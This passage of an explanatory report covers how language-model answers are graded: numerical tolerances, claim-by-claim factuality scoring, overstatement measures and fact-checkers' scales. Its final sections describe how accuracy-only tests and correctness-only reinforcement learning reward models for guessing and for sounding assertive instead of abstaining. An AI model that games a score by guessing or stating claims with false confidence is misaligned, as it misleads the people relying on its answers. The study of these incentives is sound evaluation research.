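where *κ* is roughly the largest percentage change in the answer when one input changes by 1%. Suppose a problem requires subtracting 95 from 100. Raising the 100 by 1% changes the answer from 5 to 6, an increase of 20%, so *κ* is 20 and the tolerance is 2%. Most answers are less sensitive, and the tolerance stays at 1% for any *κ* up to 10.

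*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, sets its tolerances by experiment. For each type of problem, its developers added the effect of rounding the inputs to that of rounding the final answer, then chose the tightest of five values from 0.2% to 5% that covered the total. They also simulated 97 common mistakes to see which the grader would miss. One was calibrating a radiotherapy beam without a small correction for the polarity of the detector or for the instrument that reads it. In the hardest version of the task, the grader never caught this mistake, because the error was smaller than the tolerance. Checking whether a model follows the protocol therefore requires looking at its working as well as its answer.

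Setting the tolerance slightly too wide or too narrow often makes little difference to scores. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) graded six models' answers to 670 problems at tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. Moving from 5% to 20% raised scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, so most wrong answers were not near-misses. Removing problems with faulty reference answers had a larger effect, raising scores by 6 to 18 points. In the engineering test, the models' ranking stayed the same when the tolerance was up to five times as wide.

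How a grader handles formatting can matter more than either. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) scored twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, first by strict text matching and then with a language model as judge. The two rankings had no positive correlation. Strict matching can reject "19,000 crore" (190 billion) when the reference is "Rs. 19,000 crore", although the amount is the same. One model came last under strict matching but tied for first when either method could pass an answer, because the judge accepted 93.9% of the answers that strict matching had rejected. Pall found that longer answers did not explain the disagreements.

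### Strict and lenient checks

Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, separated finding a model's answer from deciding whether it is close enough. They gave 153 numerical tasks to LAMBDA, an AI system that writes and runs code to analyze data. Its reports contain tables, code and suggestions for further work, so the answer may be one number among dozens.

The strict grader was an ordinary program that extracted numbers from the report and accepted an answer within 2% of the reference. When it rejected a report, a lenient grader, GPT-4o-mini, read the whole report, picked out the intended answer and accepted it if it was within 3%. A person then checked every task and found that LAMBDA had given the right answer in 72 of them.

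| Grader | Right answers accepted, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Strict, using the last number in the report | 19 (26%) |
| Strict, searching the passage most related to the question | 62 (86%) |
| Strict, then lenient | 70 (97%) |

None of the graders accepted any of the 81 wrong answers. The first two rows both use a 2% tolerance, so the improvement from 26% to 86% came entirely from looking for the answer in the right part of the output. In one task, LAMBDA correctly reported a probability of 0.61, but the improved strict grader extracted the 2 from a line of code that rounded the result to two decimal places.

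The easiest remedy was to ask LAMBDA for just the number. Zheng and Hsu did this up to twice when its report was unclear. Without these follow-up messages, even the lenient grader would have recognized only 25 of the 72 right answers.

The study can't show that 2% or 3% is the right tolerance, because the human reviewer also used the 3% rule. One task asked for a rate to the nearest tenth, and the answer was 4.4. An answer of 4.5 is wrong at that precision, but it would pass at 3% and fail at 2%. In another task, LAMBDA reported a p-value of 0.006 and the reference was 0.012. LAMBDA had run a one-sided test, which halves the p-value, while the reference used a two-sided test. No tolerance would have helped here, because a grader has to look at the method to tell this kind of error from a slip in arithmetic.

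The agreement on wrong answers is encouraging. However, the study covered only one system and one set of tasks, and its single reviewer could see the automated grades. A developer with different reports should check a sample by hand before trusting either grader.

### Setting a tolerance

These steps are for someone writing a reference answer:

1. Decide what the answer is for, and find the largest error that wouldn't matter for that purpose.
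2. Look the number up in several good sources. If they disagree, accept the values they support, or drop the question if they differ by more than the purpose allows.
3. Check whether the range crosses a threshold that changes the meaning of the answer. If it does, end the range there.
4. Check whether the question asks for an exact figure. If it does, require the digits to match.

| Question | Reference | Accept | Reason |
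|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly how high is Everest? | 8,849 m | 8,800 to 8,900 m | The reader wants a rough idea |
| How high is Everest, to the nearest metre? | 8,849 m | 8,849 or 8,850 m | Good surveys differ by a metre |
| What share of the vote did BSW win in Germany in 2025? | 4.98% | 4.93% to just under 5% | At 5%, the party would have entered parliament |
| Exactly how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018? | 2,111,578 | 2,111,578 | The question asks for an exact figure |

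A flat 1% tolerance would get three of these four wrong. It would accept 8,770 metres for Everest's height to the nearest metre, 5.02% for BSW, and 2,111,532 for the castle.

In the castle example, a grader can record "about 2.1 million" as true but less precise than the question required. The developer can then distinguish a model that gives the rough figure and marks it as approximate from one that makes up the remaining digits.

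Once the developer has set the ranges, grading the answers again at half and at double the tolerance shows whether the ranking of the models depends on that choice. If it does, the developer should publish the scores at each tolerance, as OfficeQA Pro does. Reading the answers whose grades changed also helps, because some of the changes will come from mistakes in the reference or from numbers that the grader took from the wrong part of the response.

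## Grading long answers claim by claim

A short factual answer usually makes one claim, but a biography or a medical explanation can make dozens, some right and some wrong. The standard way to grade a long answer is to split it into separate claims and check each one. The method comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which tested it on biographies written by three AI systems, using Wikipedia as the reference. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about eight sentences and 35 facts. About 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so marking whole sentences right or wrong would have lost a lot of information.

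The usual procedure, as Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues describe it in *FACTCORRECTOR* (2026), has five steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, short sentences that each give one piece of information.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Search a trusted source for passages that bear on the claim.
4. Label the claim as supported or not supported.
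5. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 75%. A model's FActScore is its average score on the questions it doesn't decline.

Min and colleagues avoided a "partially supported" label because people might disagree about what counts as partial. A small enough claim should be either supported or unsupported. This works well for biographies, which consist mostly of dates, jobs and places. When a system wrote that a baseball player was named Pitcher of the Year and Wikipedia had Pitcher of the Week, the claim didn't need a middle category. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels. *FActScore*'s way of extracting claims doesn't carry over to other subjects, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). A successor called VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences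 to interpret them.

An answer can also get a high basic score by saying little. Later versions therefore set a target of *K* supported claims and calculate recall, the number of supported claims divided by *K*, capped at 1. They combine recall with the original score, called precision, using the harmonic mean, as SimpleQA does. If *K* is 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, has 100% precision but 25% recall, for a combined score of 40%.

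Claim-by-claim grading also counts every claim equally, so an answer with nineteen correct facts about a drug and one dangerous dose scores 95%. *Beyond Precision* (2026) partly addresses this problem by considering importance when measuring recall. Automated checkers may also be weakest on the claims that matter most. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. All six checked the claims that directly answered the question less accurately than the supplementary ones, a difference that didn't show in the overall averages.

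### What splitting does to a qualifier

Take the sentence "In 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections on the same terms as men." It is true, but a careless split could produce these claims:

| Atomic claim | Label |
|---|---|
| New Zealand let women vote in 1893 | Supported |
| New Zealand was the first to let women vote | Not supported |
| New Zealand was self-governing | Supported |
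| Women in New Zealand voted on the same terms as men | Supported |

The second claim is false because the Wyoming Territory came first, so the true sentence scores 75%. It would have scored 50% if the split had produced only the first two claims, and 100% if the grader had left it whole. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) makes the same point about *FActScore*, whose score for a text can change with the method of splitting.

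Splitting can also hide an overstatement. "New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and Britain followed its example for some women in 1918" might become "New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893" and "Britain gave some women the vote in 1918". Both are true, so the sentence scores 100%, but neither includes the original's implication that Britain acted because of New Zealand. The method in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) guards against this by having the model identify the relationships in a sentence before splitting it.

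Real systems make such mistakes. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example in which *FActScore*'s method dropped the "1,000" from "1,000 years" in a claim about the climate. It also found that this kind of splitting tends to weaken hedges and attributions, which often keep a restatement faithful to its source. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a split preserves the truth of the original.

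Even when an answer is split perfectly into claims, grading each claim separately can miss a falsehood in how they fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built deceptive stories by rearranging only true statements. Claim-by-claim graders and models that read the whole text both detected the deception poorly, with an AUROC below 0.65 (chance is 0.5). Checking the order of events as well as the facts improved on the claim-by-claim methods by more than eight points.

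Keeping the qualifiers attached solves some of these problems, but if the grader treats the result as one claim, a single wrong qualifier makes the whole claim fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." It scores the population and each qualifier separately, so a wrong year loses one point out of three. On 157 old ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human ones by about 0.08 on average, slightly less than VeriScore's did.

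Partial credit works well when an answer gets the year wrong, but TriQua has no unit for a qualifier that the answer left out. If a model writes only that France has 64.5 million people, the checker has to detect that the figure needs a condition. Partial credit can also be too high. A drug dose with the right number but the wrong patient group might earn half the points even though it would be dangerous to follow.

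For almost-true claims, it makes sense to split a sentence when looking for evidence but judge it as a whole. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes a similar method that rescores each piece of evidence against the full claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improves accuracy only when each smaller claim has its own matching evidence. Extra context can lower accuracy, as it did for all four open models in the Japanese test when they also saw the surrounding question and answer.

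### Partial support does not make a claim false

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much a score depends on what counts as support. They gave 222 synthetic clinical questions to 14 models, along with relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model had to answer in two or three sentences and back every claim with a short quotation copied from the guidelines.

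A program checked the quotations against the text. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then read the question, one sentence of the answer and its quotations. It decided whether the quotations supported all of the sentence's points, some of them or none of them, or contradicted the sentence. The table shows some of the results as percentages of all sentences that made a clinical claim.

| Model | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a further search |
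|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 often attached no exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 almost always attached one, but the quotation usually covered only part of the sentence. For example, it wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week starting point.

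The judge was right to call this partial support, but the missing detail could easily be true and appear elsewhere in the guideline. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the judge look for passages that supported the whole claim in the sections each model had read. That search raised Claude Opus 5's figure from 37.1% to 85.1%. Anyone who took 37.1% as the model's accuracy would have concluded that most of its claims were wrong.

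After the search, 98 of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims still lacked full support. In the study's count, 13 of these had no valid quotation, 31 contained an addition for which the search found no passage, and 54 overstated their quotations. Those 54 are the most likely to be almost true, and they make up about 8% of all its claims, far below the 37.1% figure. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a supported claim may be wrong because the guideline behind it is out of date, and that an unsupported claim may be right.

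Longer sentences have more points to support. Claude Opus 5 had full support for 59% of its sentences under 25 words and 28% of those with 35 or more. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 81% and 72%. Asking for quotations that support every point raised Claude Opus 5's overall share of fully supported sentences to 54.0%. Some of that rise may be chance, because two repeats of the original test gave about 43%.

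### Telling an overstatement from an addition

When a claim went beyond its quotation, the judge first had to decide whether the quotation contained the point at all. If it did not, the judge labeled the claim an unsupported addition, however strongly it was worded. If the quotation contained a weaker version of the point, the judge chose one of three kinds of overstatement.

Suppose a guideline reads, "Adults with diabetes may benefit from evening walks, which studies associate with lower blood pressure." The table applies the four categories to this invented sentence and gives each category's total across the 14 models.

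| Fault | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Adults with diabetes may benefit from half-hour evening walks | 2,725 | 86.6% |
| Strength inflation | Adults with diabetes benefit from evening walks | 293 | 9.3% |
| Scope inflation | Adults may benefit from evening walks | 115 | 3.7% |
| Causal upgrade | Evening walks lower blood pressure in adults with diabetes | 12 | 0.4% |

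The three kinds of overstatement account for 420 (about 6%) of the 7,049 claims that had a valid quotation. The rules for choosing a category affect the counts. A claim with several faults was counted only under the first that applied, in the order causal upgrade, scope inflation, strength inflation and unsupported addition, so strength inflation was probably more common than the table shows. A claim also counted as a causal upgrade only if its quotation reported an association, which may be unusual in guidelines that consist largely of recommendations.

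Two of the researchers checked the judge on 70 claims. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.85 with each other and 0.86 and 0.81 with the judge. But this check covered only whether a claim had full, partial or no support, not the kind of fault. When GPT-5 mini judged the same answers, it found 379 overstatements, close to the original 420, but divided them differently, with 196 cases of strength inflation and 166 of scope inflation. The total is therefore more reliable than the breakdown.

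Other automated graders have agreed with people much less often. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) had two people check 100 cited claims, and they agreed on 94. The automated scorer matched each of them on only 50 to 54. A programming error that cut off some of the evidence after 1,500 characters caused part of the disagreement. Fixing it raised the matches to between 65 and 69, still too low to pass the test Cochran had set in advance.

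Graders can be too strict about numbers. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), Llama 3.3 often called claims false just because a number was rounded, until the researchers changed its instructions. Graders need rules for how much imprecision to accept in long answers, just as they do for short ones.

### Splitting the answer or the reference

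A grader with a reference answer can split the reference into claims instead of splitting the model's answer. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Xinran Zhang, 2026) compared these approaches with a holistic judge, which reads the whole answer and applies a list of criteria. The judges marked each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported.

Half of the test answers were exact copies of the reference. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, the other half gave only some of those answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the other half were false. The table shows how often two of the judges chose the expected label, in percent.

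| Method | ASQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | ASQA, GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 77.8 | 56.5 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Read it whole | 85.0 | 72.0 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| Split the reference | 97.5 | 93.3 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
| Split both | 90.0 | 80.3 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

Splitting the answer into a list of claims worked well for misconceptions, because the judge could compare each false claim with the reference. It worked badly for incomplete answers, because the list doesn't include what the answer left out. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference.

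The same reasoning should apply to missing exceptions. If a model writes that adults can take up to 4 grams of acetaminophen a day, splitting its answer into claims produces none about liver disease. Splitting a medical reference would produce a separate claim about the lower limit for people with cirrhosis, which the judge could see is missing from the answer. But the experiment removed whole answers rather than exceptions, so how well judges would notice a missing exception is still unknown.

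Splitting the reference also penalizes answers that are reasonably brief. For an ASQA question about the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, the test answer gave only the date of ratification, while the reference also covered the amendment's passage. The expected label was "partially supported", but Xinran Zhang, who labelled 60 of the answers by hand, marked this one and eight others like it as supported. Splitting the answer matched the hand labels best and splitting the reference matched them worst, though the difference was only a few answers. A grader therefore has to decide which omissions matter to the reader before choosing a method.

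### Scoring overstatement by degree

All these labels treat overstatement as either present or absent. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) defines overstatement as exaggerating a claim's scope, exclusivity or certainty, but measures only certainty because it found no dedicated measure of overstatement. The judge that Belem and colleagues used also assessed only certainty, and did so by comparing one wording with another.

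*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares a claim with the evidence behind it and scores the overstatement from 0 to 1. The researchers collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight models found the relevant evidence in the rest of each paper and scored the claims, first from the paper alone and then with its peer reviewers' comments. The comments made the scores slightly harsher, by 0.028 on average. James and colleagues then trained smaller models to predict the scores.

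To see what affects the scores, they worded one finding in four ways, without changing the evidence. The finding was about how a model's internal representations of sentences move during training.

| Claim, paraphrased | Score |
|---|---|
| Our observations suggest that movement towards the origin is one of several factors | 0.1 |
| We find that the representations move towards the origin | 0.2 |
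| The representations consistently move inwards, which clarifies neglected regions | 0.6 |
| We formally prove that the representations converge at the origin | 0.85 |

The order is sensible, and a scale like this can separate a slight exaggeration from a serious one. But the last claim, "we formally prove", is false, because the paper contained experiments and no proof. The score alone doesn't show that the claim is false rather than exaggerated, so a reader also needs the written explanation that comes with it.

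Small differences between scores also mean little. The best of the trained models was off by about 0.15 on average, more than the gap between the first two wordings. Two doctoral-level evaluators rated 30 claims on a five-point scale, and their agreement with the automated scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. James and colleagues recommend that a person read a claim more closely when it gets a high score.

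### Fact-checkers' scales

Journalists have graded partly true claims for much longer. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact uses six ratings:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| Half True | Partly accurate, but leaves out important details or context |
| Mostly False | Contains some truth but ignores critical facts |
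| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

PolitiFact's "Mostly True" label requires a statement to be accurate, so it doesn't fit a claim that is almost true but technically false. Aaron Sharockman of PolitiFact illustrates the label with Barack Obama's claim that unemployment was lower than before the financial crisis. That was right on the most common measure, though other measures were less favorable. "All mammals give birth to live young" is inaccurate as worded, so it needs a correction rather than more information. Taken literally, PolitiFact's definitions would put it closer to "False", alongside claims with no truth in them.

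The labels can also mislead readers. PolitiFact used to call its fourth rating "Barely True". Readers quoted by W. Gardner Selby of PolitiFact Texas objected that the label gave deceptive statements credit for small elements of truth, and the site renamed it "Mostly False". Voice of San Diego's *Fact Check* scale separates two faults that such a label can combine. It rates a claim "A Stretch" if critical context is missing and "Misleading" if the claim badly distorts or exaggerates something true.

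At PolitiFact, the writer recommends a rating and a panel of at least three editors decides, according to Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking*. Even so, other careful fact-checkers often choose a different rating. When the political scientist Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, she found that they gave the same rating to 49 (64%) of the 77 statements both had checked and a close rating to another 22, according to the Wikipedia article *Fact checking*. In the draft abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), Lim put Cohen's kappa at 0.52, well below the usual standard for research.

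The two outlets agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the range of "Half True" and "Mostly False". PolitiFact and the site Snopes have agreed a little more often, giving identical ratings to 521 of 749 matching claims (70%). Only one of the other 228 was a real conflict, and nearly all of them differed for understandable reasons, such as different rating scales, different dates or a focus on different parts of the claim.

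This suggests that fact-checkers often agree on the facts and disagree about how to fit them into one label. A middle rating has to combine how false the wording is, what it leaves out and how much that matters. Graders of model output can avoid much of this disagreement by recording the three separately.

### A grading sheet

The sheet below has five entries for each claim. The grader should read the whole sentence first and split it only to look for evidence.

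1. **Literal truth.** Is the claim true or false as worded? If the sources don't settle it, write "not found" rather than "false".
2. **Direction of error.** Does the claim say too much or too little? If too much, note whether the fault is in the scope, the strength or the cause.
3. **Wrong conclusion.** Write down the false belief that a reader would form.
4. **Severity.** Give 0 if there is no false belief, 1 if it would change nothing the reader does, 2 if it could change a decision, and 3 if it could lead to serious harm.
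5. **Smallest repair.** Write the shortest change that removes the false belief.

The severity levels refer to consequences because graders agree more easily on concrete questions. When Cochran had two models score the same answers, their rankings correlated at 0.81 on how well an answer connected different papers, which was defined in countable terms, and at 0.04 on the vaguer question of how well the sources supported the answer overall.

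Here is the sheet applied to three claims. The second is part of an answer to a pregnant woman whose doctor has recommended aspirin.

| | "Honey never spoils" | "Low-dose aspirin prevents preeclampsia" | "Smoking may be linked to lung cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal truth | False: honey can ferment if it absorbs enough water | False: some women who take it still develop the condition | True |
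| Direction of error | Too much (scope) | Too much (strength) | Too little |
| Wrong conclusion | An open jar in a damp cupboard will keep forever | She can't get preeclampsia, so a severe headache is nothing to worry about | Scientists are unsure whether smoking causes cancer |
| Severity | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Smallest repair | "Sealed honey keeps for years" | "Low-dose aspirin lowers the risk of preeclampsia" | "Smoking causes lung cancer" |

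Claim-by-claim scoring would count the honey and aspirin claims as wrong and the smoking claim as right. The sheet shows that the smoking claim needs correcting more urgently than the honey claim, even though only the smoking claim is literally true. A serious error can also take only a small change to fix, since the aspirin claim just needs "lowers the risk of" in place of "prevents".

A developer can compare models by counting the claims at each severity level. The developer shouldn't average the levels, because three claims like the one about honey would then count as much as the one about aspirin. If two graders give the same claim different levels, they should compare their third entries first, because they may have understood the sentence differently and arguing about the level won't reveal that.

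## Whether training rewards overstatement

A grader can record that a model wrote "prevents" where "lowers the risk of" was correct, but correcting the cause of such errors requires knowing what it is. Pretraining could teach a model to produce unsupported details. Tests that count only right answers could reward guessing, and the people who compare answers during RLHF could prefer the ones that sound sure. The evidence for these possibilities ranges from a mathematical proof to plausible argument.

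### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that learning to predict the next word leads to errors even when every training document is true. Their *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, develops the argument of their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

Suppose the training documents mention birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 people's birthdays are mentioned only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once, here 20%, to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. So about a fifth of further mentions would be of people whose birthdays the documents don't contain. A well-calibrated pretrained model writes a date about as often as real documents do, so it will write one for these people too, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

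If the training data answer *s* questions exactly once and contain *N* examples in all, the result is roughly

error rate ≥ *s* / *N*

The full theorem subtracts small terms for lucky guesses, limited data and poor calibration. It isn't useful for national capitals, which appear so often that *s* is close to zero, and models rarely get those wrong. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't remove the problem. A model that always declined to answer would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

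The proof covers models that have had only pretraining, and later stages can reduce these errors. It also classes every response as either valid or erroneous and sets edge cases aside, so it doesn't directly cover almost-true claims. But similar reasoning suggests how invented digits arise. The first digit or two of Edinburgh Castle's visitor count, 2,111,578, follow from how popular the castle is, while the last four have no pattern a model could learn. A model that saw the figure once, or never, could get the approximate size right and invent the remaining digits.

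### Falsehoods that appear often

The rarity of a fact can't explain why a model would leave the exception out of a familiar rule. To explain that, we need to know what a model learns when its training data repeats the same falsehood. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiment, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Some models trained on random errors, and others on errors that followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

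Krestnikov then measured how much probability a model gave the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced:

P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors in the training data were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long, so it had no preference for the truth. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same difference.

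Models' preference then depended on how common each rule was. They favored the false rule in 72% of comparisons when it supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. Models also failed to reject a consistent falsehood in ordinary prose. After Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in half of the Wikipedia training text, they did not favor the original paragraphs.

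One exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem, where the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. In the paper's first version, Krestnikov argued that models favor whichever system of answers is easier to compress, but withdrew that claim in the current version because two control experiments failed to support it. The current version makes no claims about commercial models.

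Popular simplifications resemble the consistent false rule. "A year is a leap year if it is divisible by four" appears across the web in nearly the same form, probably more often than the full rule. If large models learn the way Krestnikov's did, pretraining alone does little to make them favor the full rule over the short one. This is an inference, since nobody has run the experiment with real simplifications.

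The problem may be milder than in the experiment, because encyclopedias and textbooks state the exception and a model can learn that careful writing includes it. Later training can also reward the full rule. But the problem could also be worse, because the false solutions in Krestnikov's data contradicted the correct ones every time, while the two leap-year rules agree on every year from 1901 to 2099. Nearly all the examples in a model's training data would therefore fit the simplification, leaving little to correct it.

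A model that has learned both rules could still state the short one whenever the question looks casual, which may not suit the reader.

### Tests that reward guessing

On a test that counts only right answers, a model can earn points by guessing but not by saying "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gives even slight credit for admitting uncertainty. On WildBench's ten-point scale, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, while a fair response with flaws such as factual errors gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

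Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose models, data and training methods by such scores, and so end up with models that guess. The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors, as in the alternative score that Wei and colleagues suggested for SimpleQA. If a right answer earns 1, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*, a model with a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

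*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

by answering. This is above zero when *p* is greater than

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

With no penalty, the threshold *t* is 0 and any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

A model can respond sensibly to a penalty only if it has been given the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the rule in each question, much as Epoch AI told models that there was no penalty for guessing. They tried this in February 2026 on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

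They wanted to know whether the scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. In this method, the model answers a question twice, then gives its first answer if it judges that the two agree and declines to answer otherwise. The table shows each model's average score without and with the method.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
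|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method reduced errors but lowered every model's score on the ordinary test (first column), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. It raised every score under the stated rules.

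The improvement in the middle column is less impressive than it looks because the method was different there. Declining to answer could never help, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The right-hand column is a fairer test, but even there most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all, since the method also raised scores when the researchers applied the same penalty without telling the models.

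Stating the penalty did change the models' behavior. They declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, with one exception. But without the method, all four still guessed too often at penalties of 3 and 9. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

This experiment compared ways of scoring finished models and did not train a model on either kind of score. It therefore shows what accuracy tests reward, but not how much that reward has shaped the models people use.

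### The incentive for near-misses

Kalai and colleagues call their division of responses into correct, incorrect and unanswered "deliberately simple", and say that evaluations should also deal with phrases such as "I would guess". Their arithmetic extends easily to a model that can give either an exact figure or a range.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of giving an exact figure that the grader will accept, and a 90% chance of giving a range that contains the truth. If a range earns nothing, as is generally the case under SimpleQA's rules, the exact figure is the better choice when

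0.3 − 0.7*L* > 0

The exact guess therefore scores higher until *L* reaches 3/7, or about 0.43. On a plain accuracy test, where *L* is 0, the model scores best by always giving the exact figure, even though that figure is wrong 70% of the time and the range is wrong only 10%.

Ranges don't need full credit to change this. If a range that contains the truth earns *v* points and one that misses costs *L*, the range is the better choice when

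0.9*v* − 0.1*L* > 0.3 − 0.7*L*

which simplifies to *v* > (1 − 2*L*)/3. Without a penalty, the range has to earn just over a third of a point. With a penalty of 0.25, just over a sixth is enough. The credit should shrink as the range gets wider, so that vague answers don't collect it.

The same calculation explains why accuracy tests reward false precision, such as exact dates and named birthplaces, but it doesn't explain why models drop hedges. A grader that ignores hedges gives "1893" and "probably 1893" the same mark, so a model gains nothing by dropping "probably". If training also rewards stating claims too strongly, something other than accuracy tests must be responsible.

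### Training on correct answers alone

Test scores affect a model indirectly, through its developers' decisions, but in reinforcement learning the score can change the model directly. For subjects such as mathematics, developers often have a program check each answer and reward the model only when the answer is correct.

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small Qwen and Llama models this way on about 40,000 mathematical problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if necessary. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as problems with a necessary fact removed. The training still cut refusals by more than 80% in some cases, and three of the four trained models refused fewer than one in ten of these questions.

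In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers and gives the average of the rest. The researchers had removed the condition that the list starts at 1. The trained model assumed, without saying so, that the list had 18 numbers, and gave a definite answer that depended on that assumption.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining to answer them. The Llama model's refusal rate rose from 0% to 79% on one set of unanswerable mathematical problems and from 1% to 70% on unanswerable factual questions. The smallest model hardly changed on mathematics. The training modestly reduced accuracy, with one Qwen model falling from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems.

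A pilot study in *KARL* (2026) found that rewarding only correct answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B declined to answer fewer than 1% of questions after such training, even where it was usually wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes some newer reward designs that include a fixed penalty for errors.

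These experiments are the best evidence that a training reward can cause guessing, but they measured whether models answered, not how strongly they worded their answers.

### Whether raters favor assertive answers

In RLHF, the reward comes from people's preferences, so a dislike of hedges among raters could directly affect a model's wording. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of model answers with hidden instructions to sound cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, a second marked their errors and a third rated how assertive they were.

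Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may also sound assertive. But when the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves, they found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in those with a normal tone, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

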